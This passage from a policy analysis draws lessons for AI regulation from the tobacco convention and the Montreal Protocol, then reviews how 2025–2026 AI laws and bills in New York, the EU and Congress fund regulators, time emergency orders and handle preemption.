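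This is evidence that the measures work, and *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) also found that they do. The evidence doesn't show that the convention caused countries to adopt them. All five measures became significantly more common among the parties, but the sample had only ten non-parties for comparison. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) offers somewhat better evidence of that effect. It accounted for countries' policies before ratification and found that countries that had been parties for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings.

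Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested whether the treaty as a whole had changed how much people smoked. They used cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which accounted for more than 95 percent of the world's cigarettes. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985. They checked for a break in that trend after 2003, and they also used each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry to predict what consumption would have been without the treaty. Neither method showed that the worldwide decline had sped up. The result was the same when they counted from the start of negotiations in 1999 or from the year each country became bound.

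The average combined opposite results. By 2013, adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing and lobbying to places with weaker rules, though rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries. If they did, strict rules in rich countries did some harm in poorer ones. AI developers could likewise move their work to countries outside an agreement.

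The finding does not rule out that the treaty reduced smoking. In 2008, worldwide consumption would have had to differ from the model's prediction by 364 cigarettes per adult to fall outside the 95 percent range. The treaty could therefore have cut smoking by 300 cigarettes per adult a year, or 15 packs, without the drop being distinguishable from chance.

A later study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), found a more favorable result among younger people. It compared trends before and after ratification in 170 countries. Ten years after ratification, these countries had 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than if earlier trends had continued, but the confidence interval ran from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The drop was at least twice as large in the 23 countries that also raised tobacco taxes substantially.

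The two studies disagree about who benefited. In the later one, low-income countries had the fastest fall in youth smoking relative to the earlier trend, while the decline in rich countries slowed. The results differ partly because one study counted cigarettes and the other counted young smokers. Paraje and colleagues also left out China, which has about a third of the world's smokers and where state-owned companies handle most tobacco sales. The convention probably helped many countries pass stronger laws, but its effect on smoking worldwide remains uncertain.

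### When companies use treaties

Tobacco companies could also invoke investment treaties. Many countries have signed these treaties, which let a foreign company sue a government before international arbitrators if it thinks a law has treated its investment unfairly.

Philip Morris sued Uruguay in 2010 under Uruguay's investment treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had required health warnings on 80 percent of each pack and allowed only one version of each cigarette brand, which forced the company to withdraw several products. In 2016 the arbitrators rejected all the company's claims and ordered it to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs. They cited the tobacco convention as support for Uruguay's measures.

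In 2011 Australia became the first country to pass a law requiring plain cigarette packs, and its highest court upheld the law the next year. After the government had announced the plan, Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. The new owner then sued under the treaty. In December 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the case as an abuse of process because the company had reorganized to bring it, so they never decided whether plain packs broke the treaty. Several countries also challenged the law at the World Trade Organization, which finally rejected their complaints in 2020.

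Both restraints survived well-funded legal challenges, and in Uruguay's case the arbitrators could cite the convention as a standard. But the cases took more than five years and cost millions of dollars. New Zealand waited to see how Australia's disputes developed and did not pass its own plain packaging law until 2016. A company can therefore delay restraints in other countries even if it eventually loses its case.

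A foreign AI developer could try the same route against a country that suspended its model. An AI treaty could reduce that risk by stating that the restraints it requires do not breach any investment treaty between its parties.

### Ozone: dates, limits and a trade ban

In the mid-1970s scientists discovered that some manufactured chemicals destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required developed countries to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by richer countries paid for their new equipment.

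To tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, parties can adopt an "adjustment", which binds every party without another round of ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. A single government that has given in to its chemical industry therefore can't block a tighter limit. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

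The protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside. Parties could not import CFCs from these countries from 1990 or export CFCs to them from 1993. The ban later covered products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty with a growing electronics industry could have lost both its supply of CFCs and its customers. Non-parties could escape the ban by proving that they complied with the protocol's limits.

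The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was central to the protocol's success, because each new member made staying out more expensive. His argument is hard to test, because nearly every country joined and the fund gave poorer countries another reason to do so. China and India joined only after the parties agreed to create the fund.

### A domestic law that tightens with the treaty

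Congress put the protocol into US law in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Section 606 requires EPA to issue a faster phase-out schedule if the parties modify the protocol to control a substance faster than US law does. This is a statutory trigger like the bank capital thresholds, except that an international decision sets it off. EPA must also speed up the schedule if it finds that this may be necessary in light of new science or that substitutes make it practicable, but those two conditions depend on the agency's own judgment.

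The 1990 law would have let companies make some CFCs until the end of 1999. After the parties moved their phaseout date to 1996, EPA issued a rule in December 1993 that ended nearly all production four years early. The change didn't require a new act of Congress, so opponents lost a chance to weaken the schedule there. This was not a severe test, however, because President George H. W. Bush had already announced in February 1992 that the United States would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995, and the main producers were ready to switch.

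Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests, was harder to phase out. EPA had scheduled its elimination for 2001, but in 1997 the parties chose 2005 for developed countries. Congress responded by ordering EPA to follow a schedule "not more stringent than" the protocol's. The treaty was supposed to set a minimum for domestic restrictions, but Congress made it the maximum, which gave American growers four more years. Section 606 could not prevent this, because Congress wrote the trigger and can amend it.

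### What an American court would not enforce

The treaty allowed exceptions after 2005 for "critical uses" of methyl bromide that the parties approved. The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for 2005 and got 8,942. Companies could newly produce or import 7,659 tons of this, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties said that each country should allow new production only if its stocks were not enough and it had taken every feasible step to reduce use.

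EPA permitted the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the country's stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance for critical uses. If EPA had counted those stocks first, there might have been little need for new production. An industry panel joined the case on EPA's side. According to the panel's law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding, its members made or imported all the methyl bromide in the country.

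In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for EPA. The Clean Air Act required the agency to act consistently with the protocol, but the court held that the parties' later decisions on critical uses were not part of it. They were political commitments, to be enforced "through international negotiations". Judge Raymond Randolph gave the example of a treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agreed to save fuel. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he wrote, nobody would think that US law had changed.

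He added that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because an international meeting would then make law for Americans without a vote in Congress or the Senate. A few days later, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that commentators were paying particular attention to that suggestion.

The ruling did not cover adjustments, which Congress had expressly included in its definition of the protocol, but the judge's constitutional concern might apply to them too. Section 606 reduces the risk because it requires a US agency to write a rule, which companies can comment on and challenge in court. Conditions in a guideline or a meeting's decision have little legal force in the United States, even if governments firmly agreed to them. Article 5.3's guidelines would probably have the same weakness if the United States joined the tobacco convention.

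The decision helped the environmental group on one point. To sue, the group had to show an injury, and it relied on a small increase in its members' risk of skin cancer. The industry's expert put the increase at one in 200,000 over a lifetime, and EPA's expert put it at one in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four of them to develop cancer as a result of the rule, and the court found that sufficient. A campaign group suing over a dangerous AI model would struggle to produce a comparable estimate.

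### Compliance, and the help of substitutes

Compared with 1990, parties have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol originally controlled. In 2022 scientists expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Scientists discovered the treaty's most serious known violation by measuring the air. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a common CFC, after 2010, but in 2018 measurements showed that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites, and worldwide emissions fell from about 69,000 metric tons a year between 2014 and 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019. As in the Gujarat trial, measurements that the polluter did not control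 made a large difference.

The main rival explanation for the protocol's success is that industry stopped fighting it. American producers opposed limits on CFCs for years, but their trade group accepted international limits in 1986. DuPont, the largest producer, could make substitutes that would sell for more, and a worldwide limit would stop foreign competitors from taking its old customers. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries' early cuts were consistent with what those countries would have done without a treaty.

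That explanation has limits. Companies had little reason to spend money on substitutes until they expected regulation, so the talks probably encouraged the research. DuPont's support also doesn't explain why developing countries stopped using CFCs even though old equipment was cheap there.

Methyl bromide is a useful case because growers had no comparable pesticide to switch to. Producers and farmers resisted, Congress delayed the phase-out, and the treaty's parties granted large exceptions. Yet by 2006 the United States had cut its use to less than 39 percent of the 1991 level, and its last critical-use exemption ended after 2016. The treaty worked despite industry opposition, though more slowly.

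For most of the convention's history, tobacco companies, unlike DuPont, had no equally profitable substitute for their product that health officials would welcome. They therefore opposed health policy much more consistently than DuPont opposed CFC limits.

The same distinction would matter in AI. If a restraint forbids releasing unsafe models, a developer with a safer model can profit from the restraint and may defend it. If the restraint stops all development beyond a certain capability, nobody has a substitute to sell, and the politics would be more like those of tobacco control.

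### Governments can leave

The strongest objection to relying on treaties is that governments can withdraw from them. The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. His second took effect on January 27, 2026, and a separate withdrawal from the broader UN climate convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The Senate approved that convention in 1992.

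This second exit, like the first, took only one person's decision. The president ordered it in a memorandum of January 7, 2026, which covered 66 international bodies. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that these bodies no longer served American interests. Members of Congress still went to the climate talks in November, but the United States took no part in the negotiations, as Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026) reports.

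The ozone treaty is not among the 66 bodies listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Its trade restrictions would make leaving expensive, and most American companies had changed their products decades ago. Either reason could explain the omission, and so could a lack of interest. The president wrote in the memorandum that he was still reviewing further findings from the secretary of state.

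Leaving the Montreal Protocol would have less effect in the United States than leaving the Paris Agreement did. A party must give a year's notice, and the Clean Air Act's own limits on CFCs would stay in force until Congress changed them. The Paris Agreement had no comparable US law behind it and no trade penalty for leaving.

Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal from treaties. In 2023 it barred the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The Constitution doesn't say who may end a treaty, and no court has ruled on the 2023 law.

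The democratic argument for allowing exit is that voters may elect a government precisely because it promises to leave a treaty. Fewer governments would also join a treaty they could not leave. A notice period is a reasonable compromise, since it gives opponents of withdrawal time to organize. But AI could change a lot in a year, and a developer that expected its government to leave could prepare for the restraint to end.

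### What binds governments on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only broad treaty on AI that governments have signed. The council is a human rights organization with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the United States, Britain and the European Union. Signing the convention does not by itself bind a country to carry it out.

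Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess the risks those systems pose. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but the treaty lets them decide.

The exceptions remove much of what a restraint on advanced AI would cover. The convention does not apply to national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore comply without limiting how a company trains its most capable model.

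| | Tobacco convention | Montreal Protocol | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Specified laws on warnings, advertising and other matters | Numerical limits with end dates | General principles and risk assessment |
| Industry's place in policy | Governments must protect policy from it | Engineers from industry advise expert panels | No equivalent of Article 5.3 |
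| Penalty for staying outside | None | Restrictions on trade | None |
| Notice before leaving | One year | One year | A few months |

The EU's AI Act binds member states more firmly than any of these treaties does, because the European Commission can take a member state to court. However, the EU has already postponed some of the act's duties.

Researchers and campaigners have written stricter proposals. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, published a draft agreement that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The hypothetical model in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* used about 300 times as many. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, combines a treaty with licensing by national regulators, which would link the treaty to domestic law. These proposals concentrate on computing limits and on how countries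 could check one another. Keeping AI companies out of policymaking is not a prominent part of them.

Excluding AI companies completely would be hard to justify, because governments need developers' knowledge to write workable tests. The ozone treaty used industry engineers on its technical panels without letting industry decide the limits. An AI treaty could similarly let company staff give evidence to expert panels, while governments disclosed every meeting with companies, refused their drafts and kept their employees off national delegations. As the tobacco guidelines advise, it could also forbid governments to accept voluntary pledges, such as the White House's 2026 agreement with six AI companies, in place of law.

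The American court's ruling suggests that important terms should be changed by adjustment rather than in guidelines. Suppose a treaty limited training to 10²⁶ operations, and the parties later lowered the limit to 5 × 10²⁵ because algorithms had improved. A US regulator could ignore the new limit if it appeared only in a guideline. But if the parties made the change by adjustment, and a US statute like section 606 required the regulator to adopt any lower limit within six months, developers who opposed it would have to persuade Congress to change the law. They would also lobby the governments that vote on adjustments, so the voting rule would need as much care as the limit.

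Trade restrictions could be unusually effective for AI because very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a country outside the treaty would struggle to replace that supply. But the ozone treaty's trade ban worked on countries that needed what the parties sold. A similar ban would have much less effect on China or the United States, which both have large AI industries and strong reasons to build their own chips. A treaty without both of them would leave out most of the world's frontier developers.

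## AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026: which protections they contain

Without a treaty, restraints on AI developers depend on ordinary laws, which legislatures can change. New York and California have each passed a law for the largest developers, the European Union has a broader law, and members of Congress have proposed several bills. Few of these laws and bills contain any of the five protective devices. New York's law comes closest because developers pay for their regulator, but before taking effect it lost its only direct limit on releasing models.

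### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped it with California's SB 53 and a Michigan bill as measures that relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common arrangement in New York. She signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced much of the text with language modeled on SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September 2025.

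| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same as SB 53 |
| Limit on release | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
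| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New regulator | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

The June bill was more than a disclosure law because it banned unreasonably risky releases. The amended version drops that ban. It requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the state can't stop a release because the plan is poor. The amendments also cut the penalties by 90 percent. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent.

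The change from spending to revenue affects young companies. The June bill would have fully covered a start-up that had spent $400 million on training and sold almost nothing. The amended law exempts such a company from publishing a safety plan until its revenue is high enough, however capable its models are.

Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and the amendments moved it closer to what they wanted. But Hochul could defend matching California's law on the ground that it gives developers one main set of rules to follow. The evidence that industry caused the change is weaker than in California's privacy fight, where a legislator confirmed that a trade association had drafted her letter. Still, the case shows that a bill can be weakened between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. Hochul and legislative leaders negotiated the weaker text after both houses had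 passed the stronger one.

### A regulator that developers pay for

The amendments also let the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, write rules for AI developers. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. Neither the June bill nor SB 53 had these provisions.

The department works out what the office costs and divides that amount among the large developers, so the law doesn't set a dollar figure. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million. If one dropped below the revenue threshold, the other four would owe $2.5 million each and the office would lose no funding. The charge has no expiry date, and developers don't negotiate its terms every few years the way drug makers do with the FDA.

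However, even with the charge, the office depends on the yearly budget. New York's constitution forbids state agencies to spend money without an appropriation, so the governor and legislature decide how much the office may use. They could also abolish the charge with an ordinary law. The state has no ballot initiative, so supporters can't ask voters to protect the law with a one-way amendment rule.

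New York's general ethics law is stricter on former officials than the federal one. For two years, former officials may not appear before their old agency or accept pay for work on a matter before it, which bans much of the behind-the-scenes advice that federal law allows. The RAISE Act's main duties begin on January 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how the office will behave or whether developers will try to cut its budget.

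### Europe's postponed deadlines

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original 2026 deadline.

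In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. A spokesperson for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said the next day that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed a delay in November.

That sequence fits the theory that companies changed the Commission's mind, but the Commission had another reason. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were running late, and duties not yet defined in detail would have been hard to enforce. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had counted company employees and consultants as more than half the members of the committee writing the standards, but there is no good evidence that they delayed the work on purpose.

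The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The amendment that passed fixed the dates instead. This removed one decision that companies could have lobbied over, but it doesn't prevent a second postponement. The amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose AI models, which are closer to a restraint on frontier developers and had already begun in August 2025. Duties that companies have not yet had to meet are easier to postpone, because postponing them doesn't take away a protection that people already use.

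### Preemption, from a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In the United States, federal law can preempt a state's restraint even if the restraint has survived every attack within the state. Neither New York's charge on developers nor the voters' approval of Proposition 24 protects against this. A company facing several state laws may find it cheaper to lobby for one federal statute that overrides them all than to campaign in each state capital.

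A federal law's effect on state laws depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state requires reports within 24. The state can keep its shorter deadline if the federal rule is a floor, but the state's rule is void if the federal rule is a ceiling.

The first attempts in Congress would have limited state AI regulation while providing almost no federal protections. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, to fit the rules for budget bills. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt that year, through the annual defense bill, also failed.

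President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to override state laws.

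In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the three state laws on frontier developers.

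Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but that its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) therefore wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it. Carpenter and Moss recommend the same choice for weak capture, applied here to a bill that had not yet passed.

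Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the preemption of state law to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover and left states free to protect children, privacy and consumers. According to Trahan's office, this answered the main objection of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which then supported the bill.

### What the July clause would still have overridden

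The July text barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the clause, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws were safe.

The *FRONTIER Act* also set no separate date for preempting state laws, so preemption would presumably have begun as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have had another year before they had to publish a federal safety framework. During that year, they could have argued that neither state nor federal rules applied. AVERI, a research group that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, in a reaction collected by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press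 releases.

On November 18, 2026, a report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors, and to order emergency shutdowns. It also recommended independent monitors for AI laboratories. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on these recommendations from January 2027 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

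The July clause might have left California's emergency shutdown power intact, because a shutdown is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But the clause would almost certainly have blocked the independent monitors, and it would have stopped the state from requiring incident reports. California could then have had the authority to shut down a dangerous model but no reliable way to learn that it was dangerous.

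Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November that would set minimum federal standards and let states go further. By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The shift seems to have lost the bill some Republican support. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In December, Obernolte was still discussing the revision with Trahan but had not joined it. A later Congress can also turn a floor into a ceiling with a one-sentence amendment.

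### Money and leadership in the July FRONTIER Act

The July bill, the federal proposal that is easiest to judge in detail, has very few protections against industry pressure. Its fees cover only the cost of registering large developers. It provides no other funding, so writing the rules, licensing verification organizations and reading incident reports would all depend on yearly appropriations.

A poorly funded regulator could keep the bill's most important duty from ever taking effect. That duty requires the largest developers to hire a verification organization within a year after the regulator first licenses one with room for new customers. If the regulator never licensed one, that year would never begin. The bill sets no consequence for missing the 180-day deadline for the licensing rules. Even if everything happened on schedule, developers could wait about 18 months after the bill became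 law before they had to hire anyone.

The secretary of commerce would appoint the regulator's head, the under secretary for AI security, without Senate confirmation. The bill gives the under secretary no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, strong protection might not survive in court, but Congress could have required confirmation. The bill also adds no cooling-off rules for officials who leave, so only the general federal limits on contacting their former department would apply.

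State attorneys general can ask to receive incident reports and verifiers' warnings, and can sue developers for up to $1 million for each day of a violation. So a developer that had won over the Commerce Department would still face other enforcers, as companies do under California's privacy law. But the attorneys general must join through a procedure that the under secretary "may" create, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

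### Emergency orders that end by themselves

The July bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't evade it by renaming the model. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and a willful one can bring ten years in prison.

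These orders would be hard to block in court. Unless a developer challenged the law's constitutionality, no court could block a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. Even then, the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

They would hold up much less well against delay. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final order after 90. To renew a final order, the secretary must make a new written finding based on the facts at that time. If officials do nothing, the developer may release the model, whereas under the bank capital law the bank is closed if officials do nothing.

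The schedule for the provisional order is tight. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide the matter. If both use all their time, only five days remain before the order lapses. If the decision then comes six days late, the secretary can't issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force. The secretary also can't issue a new provisional order unless the facts are materially different. A six-day delay is plausible, since the FDA missed its legal deadline on Red No. 3 by more than a year.

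Renewals give a developer repeated chances to end the restraint. Keeping a model suspended for a full year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and the developer needs to win only one of these decisions to end the suspension. If it had an independent 20 percent chance of persuading the secretary against each of the last four, it would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Extra decisions would protect the restraint if the developer had to win all of them.

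The secretary alone makes all of these decisions. The secretary must consult the under secretary but may ignore the advice, and has no duty to act when a verification organization reports an imminent risk. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary declined to act, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict the model on that ground.

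There are serious reasons to let the orders lapse. An order could cost a developer billions of dollars, and a secretary might use one to punish a company the administration disliked. Short limits force the government to keep justifying its orders. But the bill already requires the secretary to cancel an order once the risk has passed. A developer can request this at any time, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The automatic lapse therefore adds protection mostly when the danger remains and the secretary has failed to act. Congress could reduce that problem by keeping an order in force until the secretary rules on the developer's request, or by having a court decide whether it should end.

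### Thresholds that can only rise

The July bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. The under secretary may raise any of these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them, and must consider every two years whether an increase is justified. The under secretary could therefore reduce the number of companies covered without another vote in Congress, but covering more would require a new statute.

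Like Proposition 24's amendment clause, this rule allows changes in only one direction, but here it is the direction that industry would normally want. For example, a developer that has spent $12 billion on AI over three years is above the $10 billion threshold for outside verification. If the under secretary raised the threshold to $15 billion, the developer could dismiss its verification organization even though its models were no safer.

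Raising a threshold set in dollars is reasonable, because inflation and higher training costs would otherwise bring in companies whose models pose little risk. Raising one set in computing power makes less sense, because even a fixed threshold covers less as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall outside the law. Congress would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with that ability.

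The clause limits the under secretary, who must choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, invite public comment, and wait at least 180 days before a change takes effect. A court could strike down an increase that ignored the evidence, if someone were able to sue.

It is unclear whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps either the clause on when emergency orders expire or the one on which direction thresholds can move. The two accounts by Hashim and colleagues don't mention these clauses, though they describe the federal floor, a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, and the absence of binding federal safety standards. Both clauses matter in assessing the revision because they affect how long a restraint lasts and which companies it reaches.

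### The stronger bills of late 2026

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Because slow reviews would delay releases, developers would want a well-staffed regulator, as drug makers do. They would also have reason to lobby for review deadlines like the FDA's, or for a clause that treats a late decision as approval.

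The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The secretary of commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

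But most of these are powers that a director could choose not to use. The consumer finance bureau also had broad powers, and its leaders chose to do very little with them.

The draft's liability rule depends less on officials. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An injured person could presumably sue even if the regulator had no money or its head opposed regulation, and Congress would have to change the law to stop such suits. But a developer would become liable only after the harm, and might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

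Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. Developers could use those 18 months to lobby for a postponement, as companies did in Europe.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban superintelligence. They announced the proposal in early September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*) and unveiled the bill on September 23. It would make the ban permanent and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a seat in the Cabinet, to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). However, the president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at will, so a president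 who opposed the ban could appoint one who would never classify a system as superintelligent.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Companies commonly offer lawmakers draft text, so the draft alone is not evidence of capture. It would become relevant if a later bill adopted its provisions and the change could be traced to Anthropic.

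| Law or bill | Funding | Trigger or discretion | Own cooling-off rule | Head of the regulator | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, amended | Charge on large developers, spent through the state budget | Duties to publish and report; no power to halt a model | No, but a general two-year state rule applies | Governor's nominee | Does not arise |
| Great American AI Act draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Appointed by commerce secretary | Overridden for three years |
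| FRONTIER Act, July | Appropriations; fees only for registration | Secretary may halt a model; orders lapse | No | Appointed by commerce secretary, unprotected | Overridden on three subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Unclear | Government may block a model | Unclear | Within Commerce Department | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | No release without approval | Unclear | Within Commerce Department | Kept |
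| SAFE AI Act draft | Unclear | Safety standards, but discretion over blocking and pacing | Unclear | Within Commerce Department | Kept |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Unclear | Flat ban on superintelligence | Unclear | Cabinet secretary, removable at will | Unclear |

All three December bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under the secretary. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues focuses on what each bill would let the government do to a dangerous model. It doesn't mention how the regulator would be funded or what its officials could do after leaving. Funding and rules for departing officials have received much less public attention than testing and licensing, although they often determined whether older regulators used their powers.

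### The next Congress

Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors can easily change the text at that point, and companies will have another chance to influence it.

The new Congress will probably be friendlier to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House.

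Even with those majorities and every Democrat in favor, a restraint would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most legislation. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Sponsors will need to offer Republicans something, and the June and July bills offered preemption.
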